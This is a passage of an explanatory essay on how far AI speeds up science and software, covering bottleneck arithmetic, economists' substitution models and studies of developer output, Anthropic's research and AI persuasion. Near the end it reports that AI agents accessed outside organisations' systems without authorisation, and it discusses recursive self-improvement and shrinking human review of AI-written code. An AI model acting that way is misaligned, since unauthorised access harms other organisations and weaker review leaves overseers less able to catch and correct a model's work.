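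Thorstad has another reason for doubt, described in Harris's *Summary* of the paper. The number of transistors on the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, yet exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Linear gains may still have large consequences, since a slightly better weather forecast can save a city from a flood. But growth in computing power does not necessarily bring equal growth in results.

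### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Suppose thinking takes a share p of the time a project needs, and AI makes the thinking s times faster while everything else takes as long as before. The project then takes (1 − p) + p/s of its original time, so

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors don't speed up a program much if many of its steps have to run one after another.

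Yudkowsky supplies a guess that we can put into the formula. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, who have computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. He thinks they might make progress 50 times faster. With s = 1,000 and a speed-up of 50,

(1 − p) + p/1,000 = 1/50, so p = 0.98/0.999 ≈ 98.1%

In this formula, then, thinking would have to take up about 98% of the time in AI research. Smaller shares give much smaller gains:

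| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2× | 2.5× | 2.5× |
| 80% | 3.6× | 5.0× | 5× |
| 90% | 5.3× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 98.1% | 8.5× | 50× | 53× |

If thinking takes 60% of a project's time, even infinitely fast thinking makes the project only two and a half times faster. *OpenAI exec envisions 25 years of science in 5* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Kevin Weil of OpenAI raised the prospect of a fivefold acceleration of science. By the same formula, that would require thinking to take up at least 80% of the time, unless the rest of the work could also be shortened.

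Yudkowsky expected the faster researchers to choose smaller experiments that finish sooner, and he didn't claim that AI researchers spend 98% of their time thinking. Suppose researchers now spend 80% of their time thinking and 20% waiting for results. If they think 1,000 times faster and cut the waiting to a tenth, the speed-up is 1 / (0.02 + 0.0008) ≈ 48, almost the same as his guess. So he could have assumed that thinking takes up a very large share of their time, or that it takes up a smaller share but good researchers can manage with much less waiting.

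His other guess, about hardware, suggests the second reading. He thought that processors 1,000 times faster would speed up AI research by at most a factor of five. A full fivefold gain would mean that computing takes about 80% of the working day, but then thinking couldn't take 98% of it. If both speed-ups would help that much, thinking and computing must each be able to partly replace the other.

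The formula measures how long one project takes, not how many projects finish each year. If a drug needs four years of design and six years of trials, instant design cuts the total from ten years to six. But if AI designs ten times as many good drugs and hospitals can test them all at once, then after the first six years, ten times as many will reach patients each year. More thinking can therefore greatly increase output even where it barely shortens each project, as long as people can expand the slow part of the work.

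### When thinking can replace the rest

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The larger σ is, the more easily extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. Let T be the amount of thinking and R the amount of everything else, each as a multiple of today's amount. A standard equation for output, also as a multiple of today's, is

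Y = [p T<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup> + (1 − p) R<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>]<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>

p is the share of today's costs that goes to thinking. When σ is 0.5 and R stays at 1, the equation becomes 1 / (p/T + 1 − p), which is the speed-up formula from earlier. At σ = 1 the equation is undefined, but its limit is T<sup>p</sup>R<sup>1−p</sup>, a product much like the rectangle's area.

The next table gives the output from 1,000 times as much thinking, with everything else unchanged:

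| Elasticity of substitution | Thinking is 60% of costs | Thinking is 90% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1× |
| 0.25 | 1.4× | 2.2× |
| 0.5 | 2.5× | 9.9× |
| 0.75 | 10× | 146× |
| 1 | 63× | 501× |
| 2 | 375× | 816× |

Raising σ from 0.5 to 0.75 increases output as much as raising the share of thinking from 60% to 90%. As thinking increases, output approaches a ceiling if σ is below 1, but grows without limit if σ is 1 or above. Two forecasters who disagree only about σ could therefore reach very different estimates, with one expecting output to double and the other expecting it to increase a hundredfold.

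Economists who expect gradual effects from AI usually put σ below 1, as Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones did in their 2019 chapter *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, growth depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve, however fast the others get better. Charles Jones now calls such tasks "weak links".

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti applied the idea to future automation in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, using a model calibrated to evidence from the American economy. In the model, automation accelerates growth, but slowly. Output is about 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and about 19% higher by 2060. Machines improve quickly at the tasks they do, but people's slower progress at the remaining tasks holds output back.

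These results depend on how much the weak links limit total output, and past data can't fully settle that. The data cover machines that took over one task at a time while people worked out how to reorganise the rest. An AI that could do the reorganising might make substitution easier than it has ever been. It could also take over the slow tasks themselves, which would then no longer improve at a human pace.

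Yudkowsky expects capable agents to look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them. He points out that the world economy didn't run out of wheat in 1200, and that it has kept growing exponentially because people either produced more of each scarce input or found a way to do without it. His extreme case is an AI that can design a protein with any shape. He argues that such an AI could build its own biological machinery and might then need little from the human economy.

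Economic history is good evidence that bottlenecks don't stop growth, which counts against Chollet's claim that self-improving systems can't grow exponentially in practice. But it doesn't show that people get around bottlenecks quickly. The world economy usually grows by a few per cent a year, and the weak-link models also produce steady growth like this. The protein example assumes the point in dispute, because a designed protein still has to work in a real cell. Kelly would expect years of failed tests before anyone had a working machine, while Yudkowsky expects a sufficiently capable designer to need few tests.

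### Amodei's estimate

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts much of the case for limits and still expects very large effects. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he proposes that we think about the marginal returns to intelligence. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes his example of an air force, which gains little from hiring pilots once it has run out of planes. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists the five limits he identifies:

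- Experiments, machines and living things take time.
- Some questions need data that nobody has yet.
- Some systems are so complex that even a far better mind could barely predict them.
- Laws, habits and people's objections slow change down.
- Physical laws make some things impossible.

Amodei argues that intelligence gradually gets around most of these limits, though not physical laws. A laboratory can design a faster experiment or run many at once. Better thinking early in drug development could also shrink the slow trials that follow, because the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs only about a quarter as many patients.

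He also thinks that a few major discoveries, made by small groups of researchers, drive most progress in biology. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but they took about 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. If many such discoveries could be made from what we already know, thinking is a larger part of the work than one would guess from the hours spent in a laboratory.

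From this, Amodei guesses that AI could bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, a tenfold acceleration. By the speed-up formula, thinking would have to take up at least 90% of research time, or the remaining work would also have to get much faster. He doesn't derive the figure from measurements, and it could be too high or too low. A critic who thinks that drug trials can't be hurried would choose a lower figure, while one who expects AI to become far more capable than the best human scientists might choose a higher one.

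### Laws, habits and organisations

Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on how people slow AI's effects than on how experiments do. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products, and argue that each has its own speed limit. Faster invention does little to speed adoption if a hospital still has to test a product, train its staff, change how they work and settle who is liable for mistakes.

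Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and gained little. The large gains came decades later, when owners rearranged whole factories around small motors on separate machines, and managers and workers learned to run them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be important, as electricity was, but they expect its effects to spread over decades.

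*Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a similar distinction between faster progress in AI models and their wider effects on society. It suggests that better capabilities will probably remove barriers to adoption less easily than people often assume. This seems especially likely when the barrier is legal permission. A better argument may persuade a regulator, but a company can't legally skip a required trial just because it has a more capable model.

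An AI, unlike an electric motor, could help redesign the factory, which weakens the comparison with electricity. It could plan the new layout, write the training manual and answer workers' questions. Software also needs much less new equipment than a factory does. But firms still have to trust the plans, and the people who would lose from a change can still oppose it. The history of electricity therefore gives good reason to expect delays, though it can't reliably predict how long they will last.

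### Bottlenecks in AI research itself

Thinking might have the largest effect in AI research, because AI research depends less on patients and permission than medicine does. But AI systems that improve their successors still need computers, data and time to train each one.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that such a loop can produce runaway growth only if the time for each round of improvement falls rapidly towards zero. Suppose each round doubles capability. If every round takes a year, capability grows exponentially but stays finite. If the first takes 12 months, the second 6, the third 3 and so on, the total time never exceeds 24 months, so in theory capability becomes infinite within two years.

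Weak links limit how far that time can fall. If a round takes ten months of thinking and two months of training, making the thinking instant cuts the round to two months, which is six times as fast. Further rounds get no shorter until someone also speeds up the training. A bottleneck like this can rule out an infinite explosion, but growth could still be alarmingly fast, since doubling every two months means a 64-fold increase in a year.

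Data could be another weak link, since teaching AI to do every job might require millions of recorded examples that take years or decades to collect. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of data would slow AI progress but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

### What Chollet holds now

Chollet has since founded an AI laboratory, Ndea, with Mike Knoop. Y Combinator's company profile, *Ndea*, gives the aim as "unprecedented scientific progress in our lifetime" and says that faster scientific progress now depends on one factor, AI that can invent and discover things independently. Much like Yudkowsky, it treats invention as the bottleneck, which is hard to reconcile with Chollet's 2017 view that the bottleneck is our surroundings rather than our brains. However, a company profile is partly an advertisement.

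Chollet still thinks intelligence has limits. *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, by Towell, quotes a more recent post in which Chollet calls intelligence a "conversion ratio", meaning how efficiently a mind turns experience into knowledge it can apply elsewhere. This ratio has a best possible value, and improving it is like making a ball rounder, where little is left to gain once the ball is nearly round. On Towell's reading, Chollet thinks people are already close to the limit and can match most of a machine's other advantages, such as perfect memory, by using tools.

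Alex Towell, a blogger, replies that a notebook can store 500 facts but can't help someone consider them all at once. His example is protein folding, which depends on thousands of simultaneous interactions. His argument is plausible, although AlphaFold's success doesn't prove that human working memory was the obstacle. GPT-6 Astra's fast learning on ARC-AGI-3 is also some evidence against the view that people are close to the limit, though Astra started with far more experience than any person has.

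Even if Chollet is right about the limit, AI could have very large effects. A million AI scientists, each only as good as the best human at learning from evidence, would add an enormous amount of thinking. His current view, unlike his 2017 essay, is therefore compatible with rapid progress.

### Two premises behind the dispute

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that science needs both thinking and contact with the world. Kelly allows that AI would accelerate research, and Yudkowsky expects researchers who think 1,000 times faster to lose most of that advantage to other delays. The disagreement is about how much of the work is thinking and how far thinking can replace the rest. In 2017, Kelly and Chollet argued that thinking is a small share of the work and can replace little of the rest, whereas Yudkowsky considers both amounts large. Amodei accepts that the other inputs matter but expects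 intelligent systems to find ways around many of them.

The answers also differ between fields. A mathematician can check a proof without a laboratory, so thinking is nearly all of the work. Researchers testing whether a drug extends people's lives have to wait for their subjects to age, unless they find an early sign that reliably predicts lifespan. A single estimate of how much AI will speed up science averages over cases as different as these.

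Early gains may be a poor guide to later ones, because thinking takes up a smaller share of a project's time as AI speeds it up. Suppose thinking takes 90% of the time and experiments take the rest. Making thinking 10 times faster speeds up the project 5.3 times, and making it 100 times faster speeds up the project 9.2 times. By then thinking takes only about 8% of the remaining time, and another tenfold improvement makes the project just 8% faster. Extrapolating from the first gain would therefore greatly overestimate the later ones, unless AI also shortened the experiments.

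## What do measurements show about AI capability reaching the world?

AI has greatly increased the amount of code that developers write, but much of the gain disappears before the software reaches users. Similarly, engineers at Anthropic produce several times as much code, but the company doesn't think its AI research moves twice as fast. AI has had faster effects in a few areas, such as persuading people in text conversations, though most of the persuasive effect faded within months.

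### From code to software that people use

Software is the best place to measure how AI's effects spread, because developers leave a record of each stage of their work. They save changes as a commit, then open a pull request to ask colleagues to review the changes and merge them into the main program. Eventually they package the program as a release that people can install.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, to help identify when each developer started using AI tools. Many developers with no recorded AI use may have been using AI tools privately, so the researchers compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier.

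The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | After adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Lines of code overstate the gain, since an AI can write 100 lines where a person would write 20. But even between pull requests and releases, the increase shrinks from 150% to 30%. More powerful tools also lose a larger share of their effect between commits and releases. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, while all three kinds of tool together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%.

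Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to the work people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so extra code does little to make up for a shortage of human work. By the equation in the previous section, if half the costs went to the automated part, even unlimited output from it would raise the total by only 26%.

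Release counts could understate the gain if developers now put more into each release, so usage is also worth checking. The researchers tracked new applications in the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, especially in the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four. The share of apps with almost no audience increased.

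The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data can't show which, and they also leave out software that companies build for business customers or for themselves.

### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one such company using internal records of 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools.

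The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI may not have caused all of that increase, so He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers in the same months. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. Output rose about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing as the developer used it more.

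Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of 14% and 18% over the whole period after adoption, but neither is clearly different from zero. These methods probably understate an effect that grows over time, but the size of that effect remains uncertain. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

The engineers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But nobody measured whether customers received twice as much useful software. The study measures work only up to the pull request, and most of the loss in the GitHub data comes after that stage.

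Code review became the bottleneck inside the company. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold.

| Share of pull requests with | Early in the study | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People still reviewed more than twice as many pull requests in total (3.1 × 68 / 89 ≈ 2.4), but they increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse. Slower damage, such as code that nobody understands well enough to repair, could take years to appear.

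More recent data suggest that reviewers elsewhere are paying less attention too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell, whether or not the code showed traces of AI. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces. Among pull requests from contributors who seemed to run fleets of agents, the share that people reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

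A randomised experiment would give a firmer estimate of how much AI speeds developers up. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran one in 2025 and found that experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. When it tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who ran several agents at once couldn't easily report how long each task took (METR, 2026). METR thinks AI probably helps developers more now than it did in the first experiment, but doesn't trust the new data enough to say how much more.

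### AI research at Anthropic

AI research is the field where a speed-up could make AI itself more capable. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

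Anthropic warns that eightfold almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was about four times as much output as they would produce without AI, and Anthropic thought even that was somewhat high. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic's Risk Report described research as significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast.

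These figures measure different things, but the gain again gets smaller as the measure gets closer to the final result. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an earlier Risk Report, METR also doubts that staff surveys can measure the speed-up accurately. The company also has a stake in its own judgement, because high figures help to sell Claude and low ones make a risk report more reassuring.

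Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. By the speed-up formula, if that 26% took no time, research would be about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). Claude also helps with work that people lead, so this isn't an estimate of the total speed-up. But it shows that AI can lead a quarter of the work without doubling the pace.

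Claude does best when someone else has chosen the goal. In one test, the goal is to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made the program about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

A more open-ended project tested whether a weak model could supervise the training of a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Claude agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and how to score it, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

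Human review also limits how much of this work is useful. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that review has become the constraint at Anthropic, as it did at the firm that He and colleagues studied. Anthropic now has Claude check every proposed code change. In the company's test on past code, these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused earlier failures of its website.

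### Is AI progress feeding itself yet?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* estimates how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if companies add no more researchers or computers. The lead author, Tom Cunningham, works at METR. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and follows a loop with three steps:

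1. A model that scores one point higher makes AI research more productive by some percentage, g.
2. More productive research finds better algorithms. The paper's threshold implies that 1% more research effort makes algorithms about 1% more efficient.
3. Better algorithms produce a more capable model. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.

One extra point therefore leads to about 6.5 × g further points. Progress sustains its own acceleration if that number is more than one, which requires g to be at least 15%. The paper's rough estimate is that g has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, so each extra point leads to about 0.6 further points (6.5 × 0.09).

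That 9% is based on how much faster engineers say they work, so it may be too high. If AI gradually made research four times as productive while the index rose 15 points, the gain per point would be ln 4 / 15, or about 9%. If AI made research only twice as productive, the gain per point would be ln 2 / 15, or about 5%, which is a third of the threshold.

The loop also seems to be getting stronger, and the paper doesn't rule out that it will soon pass the threshold. Even if the loop never passes it, AI could speed up research substantially. METR criticised Anthropic's earlier Risk Report for neglecting the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before it can do the research entirely by itself.

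### Capability and adoption

AI capability has risen steadily, while the use of AI has spread more slowly across the economy than among software developers. The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently gained about 14 to 16 points a year. The share of American firms using AI rose from about 18% to 22% in eight months, according to Census data reported in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of firms reported that AI had affected their profits, the same share as a year earlier.

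We can't tell from these numbers whether effects are growing in proportion to capability, for example by dividing a rise of six percentage points in adoption by a 15-point rise in the index. The index, like IQ, has no natural zero. A rise from 150 to 165 is an increase of 10%, but it would be 30% if Epoch AI had set every score 100 points lower. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* defines capability as e raised to the power of the index, which makes the same 15 points a 3.3-million-fold increase.

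The adoption figures also don't measure how much each firm uses AI. A bank that tries a chatbot in one office counts the same as one that reorganises every department around it. Likewise, the 37% could stay flat while the effects on profits in those firms grew. Use can deepen quickly where AI is already established. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025, and that users of its Claude Code tool average 20 hours a week with it.

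### Novices in a laboratory

Language models beat experts on some written biology tests, but those scores don't show whether the models can make a beginner competent in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the Internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the rest could use only the Internet. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025.

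The main outcome was whether participants completed three linked tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial couldn't have detected a moderate benefit. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times.

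People with AI got further through the procedures, and more of them succeeded at growing cells (69% against 55%, p = 0.059). Practical skill was one obstacle, and the models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, a capability failure that newer models may have overcome. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because beginners learn more about handling equipment by watching someone do it.

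Newer models seem better at design. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had designed proteins that attached to 14 of 15 chosen targets in laboratory tests, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* (2026). This gives some support to Yudkowsky's view that a good designer needs fewer experiments, though a protein that attaches to its target is still far from being a safe drug. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which mainly covers 2025, reports that few AI discoveries had been confirmed by experiment.

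### Persuasion in fourteen minutes

In a short text conversation, AI can already change people's opinions more than skilled humans can. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, 2026). In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging messages with an AI or a human persuader. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

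AI moved people about 14 points towards the policy, compared with the control group. Elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and done eight hours of paid research, moved them 8.3 points. Professional canvassers moved them 6.9 points.

The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote almost 300 words per message with no noticeable delay, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI's messages as short and slow as a person's, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it. The slower AI also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Limiting how much this kind of system could write therefore lowered its performance from superhuman to expert level, much as GPT-6 Astra's score depended on its harness.

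In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser.

Most of the effect did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who replied, and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. The charity conversations no longer had a detectable effect on giving. Paid participants had also agreed to read the AI's messages, whereas a campaign first has to get a stranger's attention.

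### Do fast effects need only digital access?

Some software projects have also moved very quickly. The port of Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, took 11 days. A port rebuilds an existing program in a new form, so the old version shows what the new one should do. At Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years.

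Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious security flaws in important software within weeks. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents accessed outside organisations' systems without authorisation, which shows they can affect the world directly.

All of these effects, like those in the persuasion experiments, needed only digital access, so laboratory work and new equipment didn't delay them.

But digital access is not enough for a fast effect. The new apps in the GitHub researchers' study were entirely digital, and total use still didn't rise. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview finds security flaws faster than people can repair them, so finding them is no longer the slow part of defending software. An attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw, so the same discovery could have a faster effect when an attacker uses it than when a defender does.

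A better explanation may be that effects come quickly when nobody else has to act before the work takes effect, or when the people who must act are ready. Anthropic's engineers could approve Claude's fixes themselves, and the participants in the persuasion study had agreed to a conversation. App users and overworked reviewers had made no such commitment. These examples aren't a proper test of the explanation, because people tend to report fast successes and many slower projects haven't finished.

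The company with the doubling target provides a fairer comparison, because the same developers used the same tools on old and new code. Adopting AI raised their output by 44% in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Both kinds of work were fully digital. AI may have found the older code harder to understand or its technology less familiar. He et al. could not fully separate the effects of the code's age and its technology.
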